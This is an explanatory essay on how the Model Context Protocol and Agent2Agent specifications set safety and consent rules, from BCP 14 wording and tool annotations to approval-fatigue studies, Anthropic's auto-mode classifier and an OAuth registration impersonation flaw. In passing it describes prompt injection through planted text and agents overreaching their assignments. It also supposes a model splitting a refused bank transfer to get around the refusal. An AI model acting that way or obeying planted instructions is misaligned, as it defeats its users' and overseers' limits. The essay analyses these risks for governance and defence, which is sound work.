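# How agent communication protocols set safety rules, and who answers for them

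## What agent protocols are and how a specification sets rules

An agent communication protocol is an agreed format and set of rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with tools, websites and other agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software on behalf of a person or organisation, so it needs access to software that other people run. A protocol lets developers all build to the same document, called the specification, instead of building a separate connection for each pairing of agent and tool.

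Researchers wrote such protocols decades before today's language models. In the best known, KQML and FIPA-ACL, agents exchanged beliefs and commitments in a formal logic. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols, attributes the limited uptake of these early efforts to hand-built vocabularies that worked poorly in open-ended settings. Current protocols are simpler and much more widely used. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both. Axios reported A2A's move there in August 2026 (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*).

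Engineers at technology companies wrote most of both specifications, and no legislature voted on either. Yet both cover matters that people usually expect law or contract to settle, such as whether an agent must identify itself and who may stop it.

### One request, from a person to a tool

The official Model Context Protocol (2026) guide works field by field through an example in which someone asks an AI application for the weather in San Francisco. MCP divides the software into three parts. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The host creates a client within itself to connect to each outside program it uses. These outside programs are servers, which offer tools or data and can run on the user's laptop or on a company's machines elsewhere.

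The client first fetches the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the language model. The model picks a tool, guided by descriptions that the servers' authors wrote, and produces a tool call: a structured request to run a function on a server. The host intercepts the call and sends it on through the client. Under the protocol version of 28 July 2026, the message looks roughly like this:

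```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "weather_current",
    "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco", "units": "imperial"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "example-app", "version": "1.0"}
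    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the weather function and returns a line of text. The host passes the text to the model, which writes the reply. The first line of the message refers to JSON-RPC, an older general-purpose format for requests between programs. In the `_meta` block of every request, the client must give the protocol version and its own capabilities, in this case the ability to relay a server's question to the user. The client should also give its name unless configured not to. According to the guide, the name is for debugging and compatibility.

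The person who asked about the weather appears nowhere in the message. Nor does any required field record that somebody approved the call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth, the web's usual method of letting one program act for a user inside another, to protect private resources such as a mailbox. This protection is optional, and a server that only provides weather data may not need it. The user approves the connection at an authorization server, which issues an access token to the client. The client attaches the token to every request. The token lets the client act within stated limits, known as scopes; one scope might cover reading a calendar and another changing it. If the scopes don't cover a request, the server should refuse it and list the scopes it needs, and the client can then ask for a broader token. Under the MCP draft on authorization, a server that uses OAuth must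 also check that the token was issued for it, so that a token for one server can't be used on another. A token establishes what its holder may do, but not what the user wanted done on a particular occasion.

### One task, from agent to agent

A2A instead covers cases where the program at the other end is itself an agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide on the foundation's website, gives the example of a planning agent that gets a driving route from an agent that another team built.

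The planner's software first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address. The card gives the agent's name, the organisation behind it, its skills, the addresses at which it takes requests and the login it requires. The planner could also find the card through a registry, which is a catalogue of agents or tools. The software then asks in plain words for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The receiving agent can reply immediately. For longer jobs it opens a task, which is A2A's unit of delegated work and has an identifier and a state that the planner can follow. Most states track progress, but a task can also end as "rejected" if the receiving agent declines it, or pause as "input required" or "auth required" if the agent needs more information or further authorisation. If the task succeeds, the planner receives the route as an artifact,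 A2A's word for output.

The planner does not learn how the other agent found the route. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution". Agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare, and need not share their plans or tools. Competitors can therefore work together without opening up their systems, but the planner cannot see whether the other agent calls an MCP server or passes part of the job to a third agent.

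According to the A2A Project's *key concepts* page, which predates version 1.0, credentials typically travel in web headers, outside the A2A messages. So the task describes the work, but delegation in the stricter sense, passing authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, happens largely outside the task.

### Four strengths of rule

The rules in and around a specification vary a lot in how binding they are, and the easiest way to sort them is by what happens when a developer ignores one.

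Some rules are part of the message format. A server can't run a tool call that doesn't name a tool. If an MCP request uses a version the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it does support. In A2A, a client that sends a message to a finished task also gets an error. Nobody has to enforce these rules separately, because an exchange that breaks them fails. But a format can ensure only that a booking request has a destination, not that both agents mean the same Springfield, an example Yuan and colleagues use to show that a well-formed message can still lack a shared meaning.

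Requirements marked MUST are part of the normative text, which an implementation has to follow to conform. The Model Context Protocol draft on tools requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A server that does none of this can still exchange valid messages, and its clients may never notice. The draft also requires clients to consider a server's annotations about its own tools untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Compliance with this rule is hardly observable, because the rule concerns what a developer assumes.

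SHOULD is weaker than MUST. MCP's engineers took the fixed meanings of both words from Best Current Practice 14 (BCP 14), a pair of short documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols. Scott Bradner's RFC 2119, from 1997, defines MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as a strong recommendation, from which a developer may depart for good reason after weighing the consequences. RFC 2119 left some doubt about the same words in lower case. Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 removed it in 2017 by specifying that only the capitalised words carry the defined force, so a lower-case "must" is ordinary English.

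The opening page of the Model Context Protocol draft specification adopts BCP 14, which gives key words such as "MUST" their BCP 14 meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". The same page uses a lower-case "must" in its rule that hosts obtain a user's consent before running a tool. RFC 8174 allows authors to write requirements without the key words, so the lower-case spelling does not void the consent rule, but a developer cannot tell from the word "must" how binding the rule is.

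The choice between SHOULD and MUST can be surprising. Having a human able to deny tool calls is a SHOULD in the draft on tools, as it was in the first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification and still is in the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026). The recommended tool name length of 1 to 128 characters is also a SHOULD, while the rule that a certain header annotation not be empty is a MUST.

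Engineers can fairly reply to this comparison that malformed headers stop two programs from working together, while a missing dialog box does not. RFC 2119 tells authors to use imperatives such as MUST sparingly, where interoperation requires them or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. The harm criterion seems to leave room for a stricter rule on a human's ability to refuse, if the maintainers wanted one. They do make rules stricter. For example, the authorization draft says that login servers SHOULD identify themselves in their responses, and that a future revision will probably change this to a MUST once implementers have had time to adapt.

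The remaining kind of rule is built into software. Most developers install an official software development kit (SDK) and accept its settings rather than write protocol messages by hand. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the test version of the TypeScript kit, explains that programs do not use the new protocol version by default, so the old rules still applied to any program whose developer did nothing. A2A's server software, by contrast, became stricter. Under version 0.3, it tolerated breaches of the rules on the order of messages in a stream, so those rules were effectively advice. Under 1.0, it raises an error, which Ghumare calls the most common reason that older agents break on migration.

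A default can therefore have more effect than a MUST, because it applies even if nobody reads the specification. Defaults also spread mistakes. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) points out that every server built on an official MCP kit inherits the logic inside it. Sample code probably has a similar influence. The JavaScript example in Ghumare's guide starts an A2A server with the setting `noAuthentication`. This is harmless for a demonstration on the developer's own machine, and the guide treats the real endpoint as one that requires a login, but developers copy examples. However, they can often change a default with one line of code.

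### Why a voluntary document comes to bind

Neither MCP nor A2A is legally binding, and a company that adopts one can still depart from the text. They are de facto standards, which developers follow because other developers do. Economists call this a network effect. Each host that supports MCP gives server authors more users to reach, and each new server gives hosts more reason to support MCP. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began supporting MCP in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that whoever defines the specification in such a market has significant power over the ecosystem without any formal authority.

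The main precedent for agent protocols is the internet. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations and large vendors backed OSI, a set of protocols that international standards committees were drafting. Its rival, TCP/IP, had less official support but had working software and a growing number of users. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. Despite its official backing, hardly anybody runs OSI today.

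Downloads are the usual measure of MCP adoption. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July reported close to half a billion a month across the main official kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported more than 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure shows how many people or products use MCP. As for servers, Bucknall and colleagues cite a tally of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, and Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 950 in July.

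The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that the number of organisations supporting A2A had grown from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. In the same month, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) counted over 100 technology companies, which may just be a narrower category. Declaring support takes little effort, so actual use is better evidence of adoption. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the protocol between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants the same way, so that a user can start a call or send a message through them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A on their cloud platforms. An app developer who wants Celia to reach an app's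 agent has little choice of protocol.

However, network effects mostly enforce rules that the other party can check, so they enforce the message format more than the safety advice. A server that gets the format wrong loses its partners, but a host that never asks its user to confirm anything keeps them, because the server sees the same messages either way. Something similar happened with encryption on the web. The IETF standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, in 2000, but sites worked without it, and in 2017 half of the most popular ones still did not use it by default.

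### Who writes the rules, and what to ask of them

Brad Biddle, a lawyer who works on technology standards, distinguishes three sources of standards, and Bucknall and colleagues apply his scheme to agents. A formal standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has government recognition. A consortium is led by industry and lacks that recognition. A single-promoter standard comes from one company. MCP began as Anthropic's single-promoter standard and passed to a consortium in December 2025, when Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation. Google gave up sole control of A2A within about two months of its release, moving it to the Linux Foundation. The consortium category includes both the IETF, where any individual can take part, and the Agentic AI Foundation, where companies pay for membership by tier.

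Internet scholars have long argued that people who write technical rules make public decisions. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that software code regulates behaviour, as law, social norms and markets do. In one of his examples, anyone at the University of Chicago could plug in a computer and go online anonymously, while Harvard's network admitted only registered machines. This difference in design, rather than any statute, determined whether anyone could trace a user.

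Laura DeNardis, who studies internet governance, applied the argument to standards in *Protocol Politics* (2009). An early design for IPv6, the internet's newer address system, built part of each address from a device's hardware number, so a website could have recognised the same laptop wherever it connected. Engineers at the IETF saw the problem and made a decision about privacy by writing an alternative.

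The claim that a specification sets rules is harder to defend for agent protocols. A rule worded with SHOULD leaves the decision to whoever builds the host, and an optional feature leaves it to whoever deploys the server, so a sceptic can reasonably say that these people make the decisions and the specification only permits their choices. Engineers may also leave a matter out because they didn't think of it, which is hardly a decision. The claim seems strongest where the text rules out an alternative that somebody had proposed, and where the people affected cannot easily switch to another protocol. It is weak where any company can reverse the outcome by changing a setting.

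To tell these situations apart, one can ask four questions about each: who is identified, what authority passes on, who can refuse, and who bears the loss. The weather request identifies a piece of software, by a name the software supplies, but no person. Any authority comes in a token with scopes. The host can stop the call and the server can refuse it, but whether the user can object depends on the host's design. In the A2A example, the second agent can formally refuse through the "rejected" state. Neither message specifies who bears the loss. An A2A task consists of identifiers, a state, a history and the output, so if the route is wrong and the traveller misses a flight, the parties must rely on whatever contract or law applies.

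## User consent and refusal in the Model Context Protocol

MCP's central safety rule is this: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." The sentence has been on the specification's opening page since the first version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024). Under this rule, an assistant should not delete a file or send an email until its user has agreed. It is less clear whether a host that skips this step breaks the specification.

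### Does the consent rule bind?

The rule's "must" is in lower case, so it lacks the defined force that BCP 14 gives to capitalised key words. Below the safety principles, the MCP specification adds that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementors SHOULD build robust consent flows. That SHOULD is the only capitalised key word in the page's safety section. A host that runs every tool without asking therefore departs from a recommendation, which BCP 14 allows when there is good reason, and its developer could still claim that the host conforms to MCP.

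There is some evidence that the engineers meant more than this. The Model Context Protocol's architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing "consent requirements". According to the announcement of the July release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), actions started from a server's embedded interface will go through the same "audit and consent path" as a direct tool call. This assumes that hosts have such a path.

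The wording of the neighbouring rules suggests otherwise. In the same list, "users must explicitly consent to and understand" all operations, but a specification cannot bind users, so this "must" reads as a statement of principle. The engineers also capitalise consent rules elsewhere, as in MCP's rules on elicitation (a server's questions to the user), under which a client MUST NOT open a web address from a server without the user's explicit consent. The engineers probably expected every ordinary host to ask for consent, but did not make asking a condition of conformance.

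The rule also leaves open how often a host should ask for consent. "Before invoking any tool" could mean before each call or once for each tool. The opening page adds that users should understand what each tool does before authorising its use, which fits the second reading better. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another. A host that asks at installation and again before deletions would satisfy only some of these sentences.

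### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table compares the first version of the Model Context Protocol with its *Specification* (2025) and the release of 28 July 2026. It also includes the protocol's tools pages from 2024 and 2025. The opening page for July 2026 comes from the draft as it stood two weeks before the release.

| Rule | November 2024 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
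| Opening page: consent before any tool call | "must" | "must" | "must" |
| Opening page: user approves sampling requests | "must" | "must" | absent |
| Opening page: distrust tool annotations | absent | "should" | "should" |
| Tools page: a human can deny tool calls | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Tools page: distrust tool annotations | absent | MUST | MUST |

Over twenty months the maintainers changed how programs connect but kept the consent rule at the same strength. The table also shows that the lower-case words on the opening page don't reliably indicate how strong a rule is. The opening page's "should" on annotations corresponds to a MUST on the tools page, and its "must" on consent corresponds to a SHOULD.

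The one rule to disappear concerned sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. For example, a server that fetches long documents could have them summarised without paying for its own model. A server could also request that the host include context from the user's other servers, and that context may be private. The 2024 and 2025 principles therefore required users to approve every sampling request explicitly. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) already had the weaker wording, which said that a human SHOULD be able to deny requests and that applications SHOULD let users edit the prompt.

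In April 2026, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed phasing out sampling. Few clients supported the feature, and Van Gent listed human approval among the reasons it was complex to build. The maintainers agreed to the proposal. Sampling will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the July release, and *Sampling* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps human approval as a SHOULD. But by June, the opening page of the Model Context Protocol draft no longer included the stricter principle.

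The maintainers advise servers to call a model provider directly instead of using sampling, and MCP has no approval step for those calls. Van Gent expects this to improve security, because servers can use sampling to steal data or to carry out prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks a model. This seems right for material in the user's conversation, which a server with its own model cannot request through sampling. However, the user can no longer read what a server asks a model to do with data the server already has.

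### How each party can say no

When a user denies a tool call, the host doesn't send it. The server receives no message, and the host decides what to tell the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025) recommended that when a user denied a sampling request, the client return error code -1 with the text "User rejected sampling request". In the July 2026 version, a server that needs something from the user ends the exchange with a list of what it needs, and the client repeats the original call with the answers. If the user declines a sampling request, the client doesn't have to repeat the call. If it doesn't, the server can't distinguish a refusal from a lost connection. The earlier sampling call also fails on a new-style connection because there is no channel to carry it, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python kit.

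Elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information, offers the widest range of responses. A booking server might ask for a travel date, and the client replies with "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Decline" means the user explicitly said no, while "cancel" means the user closed the dialog without choosing. Clients MUST provide clear options to decline and cancel, and servers MUST handle both. The guidance suggests that servers offer an alternative after a decline and perhaps ask again later after a cancellation. Neither reply has a field for the user's reason.

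Servers MUST NOT request passwords or payment credentials through an ordinary form. They have to send the user to a web page, and the client MUST show the full address before the user agrees to open it. An "accept" records only that the user agreed to open the page, not that they finished the payment or login.

A server can refuse by returning an error. Protocol errors are for malformed requests, while tool execution errors cover failed calls, invalid inputs and "business logic". A bank's server that won't make a transfer above a certain limit would presumably return a tool execution error, which can include an explanation in plain text. But clients SHOULD pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with different inputs. The bank's refusal reaches the model in the same form as an error about a badly formatted date, and the model could respond by splitting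 the transfer in two. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists new error codes for mismatched headers, missing capabilities and unsupported versions, but none for a refusal.

The protocol has no standard way to represent a model's own refusal. If a model doesn't make a tool call because it judges the call harmful, the server cannot distinguish this from a model that never considered the tool. In sampling, a feature that the maintainers are phasing out, the server does receive the model's answer, along with a reason for stopping. The listed reasons are the end of the model's turn, a stop sequence, the length limit and tool use. Developers may add their own values, such as "refused", but other developers' software would not recognise them. Otherwise the refusal arrives as ordinary text, which also contains any explanation the model gives.

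This makes it hard to count refusals across hosts, or for a server's developer to learn that models treat one of its tools as dangerous. There are reasons not to tell servers about refusals, though. MCP's design keeps the full conversation with the host, and a model's explanation could reveal parts of it. A hostile server could also use the explanation to reword its tool description until the model complied. A refusal code without an explanation would avoid most of these risks, though the server would still learn that a refusal happened. A2A already lets a receiving agent mark a task as "rejected".

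### Why annotations are only hints

A host that asks for the user's consent only before dangerous calls needs a way to identify them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label their tools with annotations, and a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains the four that describe behaviour. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something rather than add to it. `idempotentHint` marks a call that is safe to repeat, and `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside systems. Each default is the riskier value, so a host should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive.

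The server's author writes the labels, so a malicious author can put `readOnlyHint` on a tool that deletes files, and a host that relies on that label may skip the confirmation. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked when reviewing the original proposal how a client could use an untrustworthy flag. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving its weight up to each client.

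The tools page does not define which servers count as trusted. According to the blog post, most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted. Someone who installs a server may therefore be giving up later warnings about it, probably without realising.

Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. A tool that searches email does little harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous in a session that also includes a web page with planted instructions and a tool that can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Users often combine tools from several servers, so no server's author can label the resulting risk.

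Hosts still use the hints. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, may approve a read-only call automatically but always asks before a destructive one. Relying on the hints in this way is reasonable for a company's own servers. For a stranger's server, MCP's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, because these work even if a hint is false.

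### How people respond to approval prompts

The consent rule depends on people considering the prompts they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they review something larger than a single command.

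Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the prompt text changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and the absolute refusal rate may be too pessimistic. But a fall of this size over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

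*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises a preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. One group approved actions one by one, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance. When a prompt showed an action that went beyond the agent's assignment, the first group approved it in 96 of 238 cases (40.3%). The approval rate was 46.1% with the automated reviewer and 66.8% with self-written rules.

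The group that wrote rules saw prompts only for actions that their rules had sent to them, so the 66.8% does not show that writing rules makes people careless. But among the first 94 participants, self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than one-by-one approval (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 40 points). The size of the gap is uncertain because only 16 of the 94 were in the group that wrote rules.

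Participants in the one-by-one group thus refused about 60% of the bad actions they saw, against under 14% in Anthropic's experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the actions were different, but part of the gap probably comes from people's different tasks. Participants in the simulation were there to supervise, while Anthropic's testers had code to write, which is closer to the situation of most people who use an AI agent.

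Even attentive users can't always tell from a prompt what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often prompts succeed, because people don't file reports when a prompt prevents a loss.

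### What replaces the prompt

Many users had stopped reviewing each call before companies changed the defaults. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Other hosts let users set standing rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Copilot CLI users, for example, can allow or deny particular tools in advance.

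On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead without review. Most other actions, including calls to external tools, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the user authorised the action. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

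The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results, where an attacker could plant instructions. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged ones. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the human. This all happens inside the host, so an MCP server receives no notice of a blocked call.

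In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

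It is doubtful that auto mode satisfies MCP's consent principle, which calls for explicit consent, because the classifier infers consent from a conversation. A user who chooses the mode has arguably consented in advance to whatever the classifier lets through, but a user who never changes the default has made no explicit choice. On a strict reading, Anthropic's product falls short of a principle Anthropic published in 2024. By Anthropic's own figures, though, auto mode stops far more dangerous commands than the prompts do, and MCP's capitalised text permits both.

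### The case for leaving consent to hosts

The maintainers' first reason is that a server cannot check whether the user consented. A tool call looks the same whether or not anyone agreed to it, and a "user approved" field would only record the host's claim. The host also has access to the whole conversation and the list of other tools in the session. Servers lack this information, and MCP's designers deliberately keep them simple and unable to inspect each other.

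Hosts also serve people with different needs. According to the maintainers' post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more detailed risk labels than MCP has. One compulsory prompt would suit neither group. The measurements strengthen this argument, because if the 2024 specification had required a click before every call, it would have ruled out the classifier and probably led to much more absent-minded clicking.

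These reasons support leaving the method of consent open, but they don't explain why the user's ability to refuse should be optional. Under the elicitation rules, the client chooses the interface but MUST let the user decline or cancel. A similar rule for tool calls could require every host to let its user block a tool or stop a run, and auto mode would comply. The rule would need an exception for agents that run unattended overnight, which may be one reason the maintainers prefer SHOULD. They have not settled the matter, since the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool annotations lists the relation between annotations and human approval as an open question.

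Clients SHOULD log tool use for audit, but MCP does not require a log or any record of how a call was approved. After a harmful call, the server's operator may be able to show which tool ran and with what inputs, but not whether a person, a classifier or nobody approved it.

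## Two security flaws in the Model Context Protocol and who had to fix them

MCP's maintainers responded to one security problem by replacing the method an unfamiliar AI application used to register with a server's login system. A second problem is in how MCP's official software development kits start programs on a computer. Security researchers called it a critical vulnerability in April 2026, but Anthropic declined to change the design, so each company that builds on the kits has to protect its own product.

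### How an unfamiliar application gets access

Suppose someone wants an AI application to read the error reports that their company keeps with an online service. They paste the address of the service's MCP server into the application, whose developer may never have heard of the service. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explained in August 2025 how the application then gets access. In outline:

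1. The application's client contacts the MCP server, which turns it away and points it to the authorization server that handles logins.
2. The client gets an identifier from the authorization server. It supplies a name to show the user and a redirect address, where it will receive the result.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user logs in and sees a consent screen with the client's name.
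4. If the user approves, the authorization server sends a short-lived code to the redirect address.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.

The second step is the difficult one. With OAuth, a developer usually registers an application by hand with each service it will use. Kenton Varda, an engineer quoted by Willison (2025), points out that this assumes the developer knows the services in advance, whereas users may connect an agent to any server.

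MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no login requirements for remote servers. The Model Context Protocol specification of 26 March 2025 added OAuth and said that clients and servers SHOULD support Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which lets a client register itself automatically. The maintainers gave four reasons: clients can't know every server in advance, manual registration would create friction for users, automatic registration makes new connections seamless, and servers can set their own registration policies. According to Varda, almost nobody had implemented DCR before MCP, and DCR may be the most important feature in the specification.

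The arrangement's security depended on the last of those reasons, because a server with no registration policy will register anyone. An attacker can register a well-known application's name with a redirect address the attacker controls, then persuade a user to open a login link. The user sees the real service's login page and a familiar name. If the user approves, the code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token.

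The March 2025 text required servers to validate redirect addresses and all clients to use PKCE, a one-time secret that stops a thief from redeeming a code from someone else's login. Neither stops this attack, because the attacker registered the redirect address and started the login. The address therefore passes the check, and the attacker already has the secret.

### Tests on 119 servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such weaknesses are. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each an MCP greeting and received valid replies from 7,973. About 41% of these servers let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% relied on a fixed key, and the remaining 2,428 used OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised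 DCR. After removing duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly and servers behind company access controls, they had 119 left.

The researchers connected an ordinary MCP client to each of the 119 servers, recorded the login traffic and sent altered requests to see which ones the server would accept. They used their own accounts and checked all 379 alerts by hand, confirming 325 as flaws. Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration. Of those 115, 114 accepted any redirect address from an anonymous applicant. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the authorization code would go.

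Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offered DCR, because manual registration would have been too slow, so the 96.6% is not a share of all MCP servers, or even of all those with logins. It is debatable whether 114 developers each made a mistake. A server must accept unfamiliar addresses if it is to admit unknown web applications, and the specification recommended DCR for this situation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that servers accept only addresses that fit an approved pattern, which would stop the attack but also turn away some of the unknown applications that DCR was meant to admit.

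They also want the maintainers to change the relevant rules from SHOULD to MUST. Their own results suggest this might not be enough. The protocol had required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins without it or with a weakened form. The researchers think many developers built only what was needed to make the connection work. A legitimate client can still connect to a server that doesn't enforce PKCE, so the developer gets no error message.

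The researchers found security holes but stopped before taking over any real account. The holes were serious enough to be given nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for the redirect flaw. Two thirds of the tested servers also log in to another service on the user's behalf, so a stolen token might expose an account there too. The researchers describe one exposure of real data, which a better registration method would not have prevented. A company had put an internal customer database online through an MCP server with no login, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records.

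### The replacement for Dynamic Client Registration

The maintainers had begun to replace DCR well before this study. On 7 July 2025, Carleton and Parecki proposed in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (2025) that a client use a web address as its identifier. The application's developer publishes a short file at that address with the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the file during login and checks the redirect address against it. An attacker can't add an address to another company's file. The attacker could publish a separate file under a borrowed name, but it would be on a different domain, which the authorization server can display or block.

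Most of the maintainers' stated reasons for the change were administrative. With DCR, every new connection could add a record to the authorization server's database, and the same application on two computers counted as two clients. An administrator might find thousands of records for one product. The maintainers treated impersonation as a separate problem that "will exist regardless of how the registration process is implemented". Bucknall and colleagues cite the 96.6% figure when explaining why MCP moved away from DCR, but Zhou and colleagues published it six months after the move.

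The Model Context Protocol specification of 25 November 2025 recommended the new documents (SHOULD) and made DCR, previously recommended, optional (MAY). It also acknowledges an attack that the documents can't prevent. Because desktop applications often list a local redirect address, a malicious program on the user's computer can use a genuine application's identifier and receive the code locally, while the user sees the genuine application's name. Authorization servers MUST show the hostname of the redirect address and SHOULD add a warning for local ones. In August the maintainers had suggested a stronger remedy, in which the application's maker would sign a statement vouching for each copy, but the November specification leaves such checks optional.

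The release of 28 July 2026 deprecated Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). Under the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it and existing ones SHOULD migrate. The maintainers may remove it in any revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then, the Model Context Protocol draft on client registration tells clients to use a pre-arranged identifier if they have one, then try a metadata document, then DCR, and ask the user only if all of these fail.

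This fallback keeps applications working with older authorization servers, but it also gives those servers' operators a reason to keep registration open. As long as a server registers anyone with any address, an attacker can exploit it, even if every reputable application has switched to metadata documents.

The same release tightened other parts of the login process. For example, a client now MUST check the authorization server's identity when a response includes it, and MUST NOT reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, on the foundation's website, notes that these ideas had been familiar in OAuth deployments for years. MCP's engineers didn't add these protections until the protocol's twentieth month.

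The decision on metadata documents went through MCP's public proposal process, and the maintainers invited comments on the proposal and in an open chat channel. Parecki's name is also on the internet draft that defines the documents. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted that draft before the November release. The later decision to deprecate DCR is less well documented. The maintainers' registry cites a numbered enhancement proposal for every other deprecated feature, but only a pull request (a submitted edit to the text) for DCR.

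Until 2026, MCP had no agreed procedure for retiring a feature. According to an MCP proposal, large implementers complained at a maintainers' meeting that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt", and the core maintainers agreed on 1 April to create a procedure. The resulting policy gives developers at least twelve months' notice.

Application developers now have to host a file, which is trivial for a web company but harder for someone who distributes a free desktop program. Operators of authorization servers have to support the new method alongside the old one, and users remain at risk in the meantime. Anyone who objected could comment publicly, but MCP's two lead maintainers have final authority over the protocol.

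### Commands that start local servers

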